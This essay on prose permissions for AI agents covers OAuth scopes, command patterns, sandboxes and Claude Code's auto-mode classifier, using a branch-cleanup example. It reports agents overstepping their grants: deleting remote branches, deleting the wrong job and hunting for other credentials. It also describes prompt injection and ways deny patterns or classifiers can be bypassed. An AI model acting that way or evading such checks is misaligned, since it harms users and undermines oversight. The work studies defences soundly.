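# Permissions written in natural language for people and AI models to interpret

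## Permissions, scopes and the two kinds of reader

A permission lets someone do something they otherwise could not do or had no right to do. Computers have needed permissions since people began sharing them, and for most of that time people wrote permissions in forms that a program could check without interpreting language, such as a list of names attached to a file or a switch in a settings menu. More recently, people have also begun to give permissions in ordinary sentences. For example, someone might type "sort out my inbox, but leave anything from the school alone" to an AI assistant with access to their email. A language model, which is a program that takes in text and produces more text, then determines which messages the sentence covers.

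The sentence about the inbox is a prose permission, meaning a grant or limit in ordinary language whose effect depends on how a reader interprets it. By contrast, a program without a language model can apply a machine-checkable scope to any action and return a yes or a no. The distinction is older than AI agents. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues drew it in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (2014), written for US federal agencies on behalf of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They separate "natural language policy", which people can understand but which may be ambiguous, from "digital policy", which compiles directly into something a machine executes. They say an organisation has to translate its natural language policy into digital policy before any system can enforce it. A language model seems to make that translation unnecessary,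 because it can act on the sentence as written. A permission may therefore have two kinds of reader: programs that match actions against it, and people or models that interpret it.

### Agents and tool calls

A draft NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), defines an AI agent roughly as a system that can make decisions and take actions towards a complex goal with limited human supervision. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) also says that the agent acts on behalf of a user. In its example, a user gives an agent a one-sentence prompt to arrange a holiday, and the agent chooses the steps, which may include browsing for recommendations, searching for flights and messaging an airline's own chat agent.

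It takes those steps through tool calls. A language model by itself only produces text, and *How tool use works*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains how software turns that text into actions. A developer gives the model a list of tools (send an email, run a command, edit a file) and describes the inputs each one accepts. The model can then respond with a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Ordinary software around the model runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model may then make another request, and the cycle continues until it gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

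The model never runs anything itself, so a check can sit between its request and the execution. A person can do the check by clicking a button. A permission checker is a component, often a second language model, that automatically allows or blocks each action the agent proposes. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier now evaluates actions by default where the program used to ask the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* lists the plans with this default as Pro, Max, Ultra and Team.

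Looking something up needs permission too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts any model request that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something as a tool invocation. The paper also points out that an agent separates roles that one person used to hold. When a person deletes a file by hand, that person wants the deletion, chooses the command and holds the password. With an agent, the user asks for the deletion, the model chooses the command, a runtime holds the credentials and a separate service receives the request. That service can verify the credentials, but the user's sentence usually doesn't reach it.

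### Granting, limiting and revoking

A grant is the act or text by which a person permits an agent to do something, and its scope is the set of actions it permits. A limit takes actions out of that set ("but leave anything from the school alone"). Revoking a grant ends all or part of it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, uses "permission" more narrowly, for one particular form of access, such as reading a file as opposed to writing to it.

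South and colleagues distinguish authentication, which proves who someone is, from authorization, which determines what an identified party may do. Permissions are a matter of authorization. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request.

Revoking permission was difficult well before agents existed. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an owner who withdraws access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting that person finish may expose sensitive data, and cutting them off may wreck their work. The same problem arises when an agent is halfway through a task. Anthropic's documentation states that when a user adds or removes one of Claude Code's formal rules, the change applies from the agent's next tool call, so speed takes priority. Instructions in a prompt, according to the same documentation, affect what the model tries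 to do but not what the program allows. If a user types "stop, don't delete anything else", the model may well stop, but it still has permission to delete.

### The four parts of an access decision

Attribute-based access control, as Hu and colleagues describe it, breaks every access decision into four parts: the subject requesting access; the action, which they call an operation, such as read, edit or delete; the object acted upon; and the environment, meaning circumstances such as the time, the place or the current threat level. Subjects, objects and environments have attributes, each a name with a value, like "department: cardiology". A policy states which combinations are acceptable. When a request arrives, the access control mechanism looks up the policy and the relevant attributes, computes a decision and enforces it.

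In the guide's hospital example, the rule is that all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. Nancy Smith, a nurse practitioner in cardiology, asks to view one and is allowed to. That rule alone would not let her delete the record, because deleting is a different action, and it would not let a porter view it, because a porter is a different subject. A further clause limiting access to working hours would add a condition on the environment. The guide also allows the subject to be a "non-person entity", such as an autonomous service, provided that it acts on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority to perform the operation.

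For one agent working for one user, the scope of a grant is the set of all triples (action, object, environment) for which the answer is "allow". A machine-checkable permission determines this set once the attributes are known. A prose permission determines it only after a person or AI model has settled on a reading, meaning one interpretation of the words, and different readings can give different scopes.

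*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents using this scheme, holding the subject fixed and varying how clearly an instruction conveys each of the other parts. The paper uses "environment" more loosely than NIST does, to mean whether an action affects a contained development system or a shared production system, the live one that others depend on. In NIST's terms that is arguably an attribute of the object, since the guide reserves environment conditions for facts independent of subject and object.

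The principle of least privilege is the standing advice on how large a scope should be. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. They added that it also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. NIST's glossary still defines *least privilege* in much the same way, as restricting access to the minimum necessary for assigned tasks.

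The principle of least privilege assumes that somebody can say in advance what the job requires. This is feasible for a payroll program. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent that chooses its steps as it goes, since the actions it will need may not be predictable at deployment. Describing the job in prose makes this harder, because nobody can work out the minimum privileges for "tidy up the shared folder" before deciding what tidying up includes.

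### What a grant looks like

Grants come in several forms, which differ in how much interpretation they require. The wordings below are illustrative, except for the command pattern, which comes from Anthropic's documentation.

| Form | Example | What settles the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Phone dialog | "Allow this app to use your location?" | The phone's operating system opens or closes access to the location data |
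| OAuth consent screen | "This app wants to view your calendar" | The calendar service compares each request with the access on record |
| Command pattern | `Bash(git log *)` | A program compares the text of each command with the pattern |
| Standing instruction file | "Ask me before changing anything in the billing folder" | A model interprets the file alongside the current task |
| One-line task request | "Clean up my old branches" | A model interprets the sentence as it works |

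OAuth is a standard that lets a service issue a token giving an app or agent access to a user's account. A command pattern can allow any command that begins with `git log`, which shows a software project's history. The broader pattern `Bash(git *)` would allow every `git` command, including those that delete things. Patterns can also forbid actions. For example, a sample settings file in Anthropic's documentation allows commands that run tests and blocks the agent from reading a folder named "secrets".

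The same limit can often take either form. South and colleagues consider an agent that buys a flight. The user could paste their card details into the conversation and tell the agent to stick to a budget, but the budget then holds only as long as the model reliably follows it. Or the user could authorise purchases at particular booking services, which store the card securely and where the same budget could be enforced as an explicit spending limit.

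Some grants address both kinds of reader at once. An approval prompt in Claude Code's documentation shows the description "Run the test suite" above the command `npm test` and offers the option to stop asking about `npm test *`. The description helps the person decide. If the person chooses that option, the program saves the pattern and applies it in future sessions anywhere in the same repository, even if the test suite has changed.

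### Twenty branches

Programmers keep their code in a repository, which records every change. A branch is a named line of work in the repository where someone can make changes without affecting the main version, and old branches pile up. In an invented example, a user whose repository has 20 old branches types "clean up my old branches" to a coding agent.

Six of the 20 are local branches on the user's computer, and the user has already merged their changes into the main version. Four are the user's stale remote branches, which are on the team's shared server and which nobody has touched for months. Three more stale remote branches belong to colleagues. The other seven are in active use. Suppose also that the agent works through the user's account, which has the right to delete any of the 20.

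The case is based on an example in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which was adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the remote branches, constructed a pattern to match some of them and issued a delete. Anthropic says its permission checker would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only local branches. The invented request adds the word "my", which helps only partly. The reader still has to infer the action from "clean up" and the object from "my old branches", and the request doesn't mention the environment. Depending on the reading, it covers 6, 10 or 13 of the 20 branches.

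### Meaning, text, belief and enforcement

"Permission" in everyday use can mean what the person meant, what the text covers, what the person believes they have granted, or what the system allows. In the branch case, all four can differ. Suppose the user meant the six merged local branches. On an ordinary reading, the text also covers the four stale remote ones, since they too are old and belong to the user. The user believes the agent can reach only the user's own computer. The system would allow the agent to delete all 20 branches.

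What a person means to permit and what they believe they have permitted are the hardest to tell apart, but they can differ. Someone who wants an app to see next week's meetings may knowingly accept a consent screen that gives it access to the entire calendar, because the screen offers nothing narrower. They correctly believe that they have permitted more than they wanted. With approval prompts, a person's belief can match what they wanted but be wrong. Claude Code lets a user attach a comment when answering "Yes", and according to Anthropic's documentation, the program runs the action first and passes the comment to the model after the result. A user who approves a deletion and adds "but only the local ones" may believe that they have set a condition, but the deletion runs before the model receives the comment.

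Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability holds that users make fewer mistakes the more closely a protection mechanism matches their mental image of what they want to protect, and that they make errors when they must translate that image into a very different specification language. By this principle, prose permissions should be a large improvement, because users can say what they want. But the model now does the translation, and unless the agent shows its interpretation before acting, users have no specification to compare with what they had in mind.

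Calling an action "out of scope" therefore means little without naming the standard. Deleting the user's four stale remote branches goes beyond what this user meant, but the text arguably covers it and the system allows it. Researchers have used different standards. For every test task, Ji and colleagues list which objects the agent should change and which it must leave alone, then compare the state of the system before and after. Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, so its standard relies on people's reactions. The two standards can disagree, because an employee may not object to a deletion that a written list would have ruled out.

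## What a machine-checkable scope can and cannot settle

The user with 20 branches could instead have permitted the agent to delete any branch that is on this computer and whose changes are already in the main version. This permission is machine-checkable because a short program can look up both facts for any branch, so nobody has to interpret "old" or "clean up".

The program always gives the same answer to the same request in the same circumstances. If the agent asks twice to delete a merged local branch, the program allows it both times, but the answer should change if somebody adds unmerged work to the branch between the two requests. The system in Ibrahim and Li's *Overlaying Governance* (2026) works out permissions from recorded relationships, such as who owns a document, and takes the context of each request as another input.

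The program can classify any action as permitted or not. It rejects deleting a colleague's remote branch, and also sending an email, because the permission covers only certain deletions. Real systems sometimes need a default for requests they can't analyse. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a permission system for coding agents that rejects some kinds of nested command outright. Claude Code asks the user when it can't fully parse a command, so, strictly speaking, its rules leave the action undecided.

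The program can also compare two scopes and tell whether one contains the other. Everything that "merged local branches" permits, "local branches" permits too. Bouras and colleagues define this formally. They represent a scope as a type of effect (read, write or execute) together with a test φ, which returns true or false for the arguments of a tool call. For the same type of effect, a scope with test φ′ is no broader than one with test φ when

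∀a. φ′(a) ⇒ φ(a)

One permission is contained in another if any arguments that pass its test also pass the other's. For example, permission to write to one file in a folder is contained in permission to write anywhere in that folder. CapScope can check this because it stores scopes as folder paths and lists of permitted command prefixes. If the tests could be arbitrary code, no method could compare them in every case.

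Comparing scopes allows one agent to hand work to another without handing over extra authority. *AGENTCAP* (2026) proposes a permission layer for agents in which each handover keeps the same authorised action and resource, and can never increase the time limit or budget.

A language model comes fairly close to having the first two properties. Its answers are largely repeatable under settings that remove most of the randomness from its output, and it can classify any action as permitted or not. But no calculation shows whether "tidy up my branches" permits more than "clean up my old branches". To find out, someone would have to test every possible action against both sentences.

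### How an OAuth scope works

The current version of OAuth dates from Hardt's *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (2012). *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft of its successor, describes the problem OAuth solves. Without OAuth, an app that needs somebody's bank records has to ask for their password. The app can then do far more than read records, and the user can cut it off only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other app that uses it.

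With OAuth, a budgeting app gets the records as follows:

1. The app sends the user to the bank's authorization server, with a request that names the scope it wants, such as `read_transactions`.
2. The user logs in there and approves the request. The app never sees the password.
3. The authorization server gives the app a credential that represents the approval.
4. The app identifies itself to the authorization server and presents that credential.
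5. The server issues an access token with a particular scope and lifetime.
6. The app sends the token to the server that holds the records.
7. That server validates the token, checks that its scope covers the request and returns the records.

The scope is one or more strings separated by spaces. OAuth doesn't define these strings. Each authorization server defines its own, so `read_transactions` covers whatever operations the bank has assigned to it. Each extra string adds access, which makes scopes easy to compare. If every string in one scope also appears in another, the first is no broader than the second. An app can therefore obtain further tokens with the same or a narrower scope without asking the user again.

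Software can check all of this, but a user may still not know what they have granted. Hardt and colleagues let the authorization server decide whether a grant covers only what the user has just approved or also includes scopes the user approved earlier for the same app. The service also chooses how finely to divide access. A bank may offer only one scope string for all transfers, much as Android's permission groups bundle several kinds of access.

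### A bank transfer with and without details

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), an internet standard by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, gives "transfer an amount of 45 Euros to Merchant A" as an example of a permission that a plain scope can't express. It adds a structured object to the authorization request. The object's type, such as a payment, determines which fields it may contain. In its payment example, the fields include the currency, the amount, and the payee's name and account number.

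Suppose a user wants an agent to pay a €45 invoice from Merchant A by 15 June. The bank could offer either a plain `transfer` scope or a detailed one that permits a single payment of €45 to Merchant A's account on or before that date.

| Payment the agent requests | Plain `transfer` scope | Detailed scope |
|---|---|---|
| €45 to Merchant A on 10 June | Allow | Allow |
| €450 to Merchant A on 10 June | Allow | Refuse |
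| €45 to Merchant B on 10 June | Allow | Refuse |
| €45 to Merchant A on 10 July | Allow | Refuse |
| €45 to Merchant A on 10 June, though the user paid the invoice in cash yesterday | Allow | Allow |

The detailed scope stops a wrong amount, a wrong payee and a late payment. It can't stop the duplicate in the last row, because the bank has no record of the cash payment. If the agent added an "only if this is still unpaid" field that the bank had not defined, the standard would require the bank's authorization server to reject the request. The bank could define the field, but its program could check the condition only if some system recorded whether the user had paid.

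Somebody also has to decide what each field means. The published payment example has no date field. The access token can carry an expiry time, but that limits when an app may use the token and doesn't set the payment date. A bank could add a date field, because the standard allows each service to extend the format. The bank would also have to specify whether €45 is an exact amount or a ceiling, and whether the agent may pay it more than once.

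Detailed scopes are harder to compare than strings. Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests, because each service gives its fields their own meaning. For example, permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. The authorization server needs a comparison rule for each type, so the third property holds only where someone has written that rule.

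Users see even a precise object as words on a consent screen. The standard requires the server to present everything in the request, but each service decides how to display it, and the meaning isn't always intuitive. For example, an object that lists "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos" grants both actions on both kinds of data. To let an app read contacts and change photos, and nothing else, the request needs two separate objects.

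### Command patterns match the form of a command

Coding agents work largely through the shell, which is less orderly than a bank's payment service because a typed command can start almost any program on the computer. Claude Code's command patterns are permission rules about the text of those commands. Anthropic explains that the program first checks rules that deny a command, then rules that require it to ask the user, then rules that allow the command. The first match decides, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes similar settings for a code editor's agent, which let users choose which tools run automatically and which need approval.

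With command patterns, the same text always matches the same rules. But commands with similar text can have very different effects, and there can be more than one way to write a command that does the same thing.

A rule that looks narrow can therefore allow almost everything. Some programs exist to run other programs, so a rule that allows one of them with any arguments also allows whatever the agent tells it to run. Similarly, a rule that allows an interpreter, which executes code in a language such as Python, lets the agent write and run code that does nearly anything the user's account can do. Even permission to run tests is broader than it sounds. Bouras and colleagues point out that a testing program loads and executes the project's own code, so the effect of an allowed test command depends on what that code contains.

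According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule covers the way Claude usually writes a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program", so the rule may not match if the agent starts the same program in another form. Anthropic also calls patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". For example, a rule intended to allow downloads from one website can miss a legitimate download from that site because the options come in a different order.

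Better analysis of the text helps with some of this. Claude Code and CapScope both split a compound command and require permission for each part. A sandbox instead restricts effects directly, by having the operating system limit what a running program can reach. The University of Vermont's guidance for its Claude Code users explains that the program evaluates permission rules before a tool runs, while a sandbox governs shell commands and every process they start, whatever the command does.

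A sandbox's scope, a set of files and network connections, is also machine-checkable. But an action's effect on the computer may not reveal the effect people care about. Anthropic notes that sending code to a repository can be routine or a leak, depending on where the code goes. A sandbox that permits connections to a code-hosting service wouldn't distinguish the team's private repository from a public one on the same service.

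### The rules that users write

Many users choose very broad rules. In its August 2026 post on making a classifier the default in Claude Code, Anthropic reports that, as of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule allowing shell commands. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters, which it considers "essentially equivalent in practice".

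The post doesn't make clear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. In the first case, about 48% of active users have a nearly unlimited rule, and almost nobody who wrote a rule kept to narrow ones. In the second, about 24% of active users have a nearly unlimited rule. Anthropic used the figures to argue for its classifier, and they don't measure how often a broad rule led to harm. They do show that a precise rule language doesn't by itself produce narrow permissions. Claude Code now suspends the broadest allow rules while the classifier is on, because commands that matched them would otherwise skip it.

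*Stop asking me* (2026), a blog post by a Claude Code user, suggests how people arrive at such rules. The user was frustrated by interruptions while the agent read log files, so they replaced rules for individual commands with one that allowed every shell command and three that blocked wholesale deletion. This stopped the interruptions, but the user acknowledges that it also permitted far more than reading logs, and that the three deletion rules don't protect a cloud account, a database or a messaging service.

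### The argument for keeping authority outside language

Despite these weaknesses, many security researchers want permissions in machine-checkable form. Their argument begins with how little a sentence specifies. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, use the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and doesn't settle whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket or who may see the user's identity documents. They want a separate layer to turn such a request into named resources, permitted operations, limits on value and time, and rules about when the agent must seek approval.

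A second reason is that any instruction in a prompt, like a budget typed into a conversation, holds only as long as the model follows it. In an example from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a model told to act as a research analyst can still construct a valid order to a broker. *AGENTCAP* therefore treats every action a model proposes as an untrusted request.

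It is reasonable to distrust a permission that exists only as text for a model to interpret, because the model reads the user's permission and an attacker's text in much the same way. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a file or a web page, and those instructions can influence how the model interprets the permission. A scope that a separate program stores and checks doesn't change when the model reads something new.

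Bouras and colleagues tested this protection on five small Python projects, each with one bug. One agent coordinated the repair and delegated to others that ran the tests, edited the code and verified the result. The researchers planted an instruction in places such as the project's documentation or its test output. Following it meant taking an action that looked plausible but wasn't needed for the repair. They ran each of four permission arrangements 75 times.

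| Permission arrangement | Runs in which the planted action took effect | Repairs completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 |
| One scope for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 |
| CapScope, with a separate scope for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 |

With CapScope, the model still proposed the planted action in 34 runs, so much of the protection came from the checks. The test used one model and small tasks, and it included no arrangement in which prose alone set the limits. Three of the four arrangements had machine-checkable rules, and one of those, the list of forbidden actions, achieved almost nothing. The result is therefore better evidence for narrow scopes than for machine-checkable scopes in general. Runs with the narrow scopes took 316 seconds on average, compared with 145 with no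 restrictions, partly because the model often retried refused actions. In two runs, the repair failed because the scope left out permission to edit the file with the bug.

### What fixed scopes can't express

The main objection to machine-checkable scopes, which those two failures illustrate, is that nobody can fully predict which actions the work will need. The same problem makes least privilege hard to apply to agents. The usual remedy is a broader scope, which permits a great deal that the task doesn't require. Ibrahim and Li add that an OAuth token's contents stay the same while circumstances change.

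A scope also doesn't restrict why an agent uses its access. Someone might let an agent read their medical letters to book a follow-up appointment. The same permission lets the agent read them for any other reason, and if it can also send messages, it can pass on what it read. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that CapScope doesn't prevent an agent from moving data through a permitted read and a permitted write. Zhu and Cai make the broader point that a series of individually permitted actions can produce a result that nobody would have permitted. Surapani and colleagues list how to limit such combined effects among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

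The objection is stronger for purpose than for context. Ibrahim and Li themselves show that a machine-checkable permission can depend on circumstances. It can expire after ten seconds, for example, or let an agent read a mailbox only from inside the company's network. They also suggest limiting which resources an agent can use instead of listing every operation, so that it may edit proposals but not budgets. Such conditions work when a system records the facts they depend on. No comparable record shows why an agent opened a letter. Zhu and Cai note that a fluent account is not verification, so the agent's own explanation isn't reliable evidence of its purpose.

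Ibrahim and Li favour fixed policies that a program evaluates, and doubt that instructions in a prompt can reliably stop injections once an agent has powerful tools. Zhu and Cai accept that people will keep stating what they want in ordinary language, and propose compiling these statements into a policy that a person can review. PAuth and similar systems attempt to derive scopes from requests in this way. The program that enforces the policy can't correct a mistake in the translation. If "my old branches" becomes a list of 13 branches when the user meant six, the program will allow all 13 deletions.

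## How a prose rule becomes a decision to allow or block

A system can keep a rule as a sentence, rather than translate it into a fixed scope, and have a model apply it to each action as it comes up. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic, auto mode is now the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

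Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, so that it understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking somebody else's branch for its own. An attacker may have planted instructions in something it read. Or the model may be pursuing its own goal, though Anthropic says it doesn't currently see this in practice. The company tuned the classifier for the first two because it had real examples of them. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster and tried to delete it. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials.

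### One deletion, step by step

Suppose the user with 20 branches has typed "clean up my old branches", and that one of their four stale remote branches has the name `search-fix`. The agent proposes the command `git push origin --delete search-fix`, which would delete it from the team's server. Anthropic describes a fixed order of steps, in which the first match decides:

1. Claude Code compares the command with the user's allow, ask and deny rules. These are command patterns, so no model takes part.
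2. If no rule matches, the program approves actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project's folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason, which in most sessions is just the name of the rule.

The first step can settle this case. Git treats deleting a remote branch as a kind of push, so a rule to ask before any `git push` command would trigger a prompt. An allow rule with the same pattern, perhaps written for routine uploads, would apparently let the deletion run before the classifier saw it. Auto mode suspends only the broadest allow rules, and Anthropic warns that a narrow one can still let a destructive argument through. An optional setting sends almost all shell commands to the classifier, but this adds a delay.

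If no rule matches, the command goes to the classifier, which has two stages. According to Anthropic, the first stage answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". The second stage runs only if the first flags the action, and it reasons about the same material before deciding.

After a block, the program tells the agent to find a safer path and not to work around the decision. Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and the user gets prompts again. At launch, Claude Code ended a session at either limit if there was no user to prompt. Anthropic now says that in such sessions the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

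### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

When Claude Code itself sends a request to the classifier, it includes the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from read-only lookups) and the project's instruction file. It leaves out the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now carry out the check as part of the session's ordinary model requests.

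Anthropic removes the agent's messages because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision. The agent might write that the user implicitly approved the deletion earlier, or that the branch is definitely its own, and the classifier might treat the claim as true. Anthropic removes the tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. If a file tells the agent to post the user's passwords to a web address, the classifier doesn't see the file, but it does see any command the agent issues to post them.

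Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Including the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. The classifier had its lowest miss rate when it saw only the tool calls, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. In that test, including the user's messages helped mainly because the classifier approved more legitimate actions, though it also let a few more dangerous ones through.

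Removing the tool results also removes information the classifier may need. The agent learns who owns each branch from command output that the classifier doesn't read. Unless a branch's name identifies its owner, deleting one of the user's four stale remote branches looks the same to the classifier as deleting one of the three that belong to colleagues. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with job names. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

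Claude Code now supplies some facts itself. According to Anthropic, before a command that would discard uncommitted work, the program checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. Users can also write a script that adds notes to a tool's result for the classifier. Such a script could presumably report who owns a branch, but only if someone anticipated the need for that information.

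### Four tiers of prose rules

The classifier's own rules are sentences too. Anthropic sorts them into four tiers, in order of precedence:

- **Hard deny** rules block an action whatever the user has said. The built-in one concerns sending sensitive data to outsiders.
- **Soft deny** rules block destructive or risky actions unless something in the next two tiers clears them. One covers force-pushing, which overwrites a branch's history on the server.
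- **Allow** rules make exceptions to soft deny rules.
- **Explicit user intent** clears any soft block that remains.

To count as explicit, the user's message must directly and specifically describe "the exact action Claude is about to take". Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Anthropic says the message must also identify what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch that the agent would overwrite, so "you can force-push" alone doesn't clear the block. An approval covers one action unless the user makes clear that it also applies to future actions.

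In the branch case, no built-in hard deny rule applies to the deletion of `search-fix`. One default soft block covers deleting a lasting resource that the agent didn't create in the session and the user didn't name. The default exceptions allow pushes to any ordinary branch of the current repository, and the deletion is technically a push. But Anthropic tells the classifier to judge a command by its real effect, not its surface text, so the exception shouldn't help. The decision should then depend on what the user said. The table shows the expected result under the documented rules for different wordings, although a model makes the decision and may depart from them.

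| What the user has written | Deleting `search-fix` from the server | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up my old branches" | Block | A general request names no branch |
| "You can delete branches" | Block | It names the verb and nothing else |
| "Delete search-fix from the server" | Allow | It names the action and the branch |
| The same, but the organisation has a hard deny rule against deleting remote branches | Block | User intent can't clear a hard deny rule |
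| "Clean up my old branches", plus an allow rule for deleting the user's own stale remote branches | Uncertain | The classifier may be unable to tell whose branch it is |

The six merged local branches are harder to classify because Anthropic's rules for interpreting a prose permission are also written in prose, and here they support two readings. Anthropic says that "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion, which seems to cover these branches. But it also justifies blocking the remote deletion by saying the user may have meant only local branches, which implies that deleting local ones would have been acceptable. Little would be lost either way, since the main version already contains the changes from these six branches.

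The test for explicit intent also depends on what the user said, not on what the user has a right to do. If the user asks the agent to delete a colleague's branch by name, the message meets the test even if the colleague hasn't agreed. A hard deny rule could prevent the deletion. Access controls on the server could too, but in this example the user's account can delete all 20 branches.

Users can also add limits in conversation. If someone types "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until a later message lifts the limit, even if the agent concludes that the condition has been met. The classifier reads the limit from the conversation at each check, not from a stored rule, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

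### Who writes the rules

Much of the prose comes from CLAUDE.md, a file where users keep standing instructions for the agent. Anthropic says the classifier reads the same content, so a line such as "never force push" guides both the agent and the classifier. Users don't have to write their instructions twice, but a badly worded line can mislead both models in the same way, so the two checks aren't fully independent.

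Users and organisations can also write entries for the classifier that describe the systems they trust or add rules to the tiers. These entries are "prose, not regex or tool patterns" (a regex is a formal notation for matching text), and Anthropic suggests writing them as if describing the infrastructure to a new engineer. The classifier ignores such entries if they are stored in the project's own folder, because otherwise a downloaded project could bring its own allow rules. But it does read the project's CLAUDE.md, so a project's author can still give it text through that file.

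When an organisation and a developer both write entries, Claude Code combines them. The developer can't remove the organisation's entries, but can add an allow rule that overrides one of its soft deny rules. For example, if the organisation has a soft deny rule against deleting branches on the server, a developer's entry allowing stale branches to be deleted would override it. Anthropic says the combination is "not a hard policy boundary".

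An organisation that wants a firm boundary has two options. A hard deny rule holds regardless of the user's wishes, but a model still has to recognise that an action falls under it. A deny pattern in the organisation's managed settings takes effect before the classifier and nobody can override it, but it applies only to commands that fit the pattern. For instance, a pattern written for `git push` doesn't match `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same thing from another folder. Either option can miss an action it was meant to block, so using both makes sense where the damage would be serious.

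People can also remove rules by accident. A custom list replaces the built-in one unless it includes the entry `"$defaults"`. Someone who writes a single soft deny rule about branches and forgets that entry loses the built-in soft blocks on force-pushes and production deployments. The command `claude auto-mode critique` has an AI review custom entries and flag any that are ambiguous, redundant or likely to cause false blocks. It doesn't review the one-line requests that users type while working, which are probably vaguer.

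Anthropic also revises the built-in rules. At launch, the rules blocked pushing directly to a repository's main branch, but the November 2026 documentation lists pushes to that branch among the actions allowed by default.

### The first published evaluation

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, on its set of 52 real overeager actions, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

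| | False-block rate, 10,000 real calls | Miss rate, 52 overeager actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false blocks by about 95%, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% figure matters most for prose permissions because it concerns agents that went too far while trying to do what the user wanted. It corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that somebody refused or flagged, so it doesn't measure how the classifier handles actions that people overlook.

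In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about consent. In one example, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change awaiting review), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. The documentation uses almost the same request as an example of what doesn't count as explicit intent. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A clear written test for consent therefore doesn't ensure that a model applies it.

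Anthropic considers the classifier a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action. These results come from a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5, so today's rates may differ.

### OpenAI's Auto-review starts from a sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines a machine-checkable boundary with a model's judgement. By default, it works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit within chosen folders and run local commands without network access. Anything beyond that needs approval. A second agent can answer these requests in place of the user, according to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature of that name. The documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same.

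Deleting `search-fix` from the team's server requires a network connection, so the request would go to the reviewer. An action that stays inside the sandbox never goes to the reviewer, even if it plainly conflicts with what the user asked for. Auto mode has a similar gap, since it approves most edits inside the project's folder without running the classifier. In both products, protecting a particular file in that folder requires either a fixed rule or reliance on the agent.

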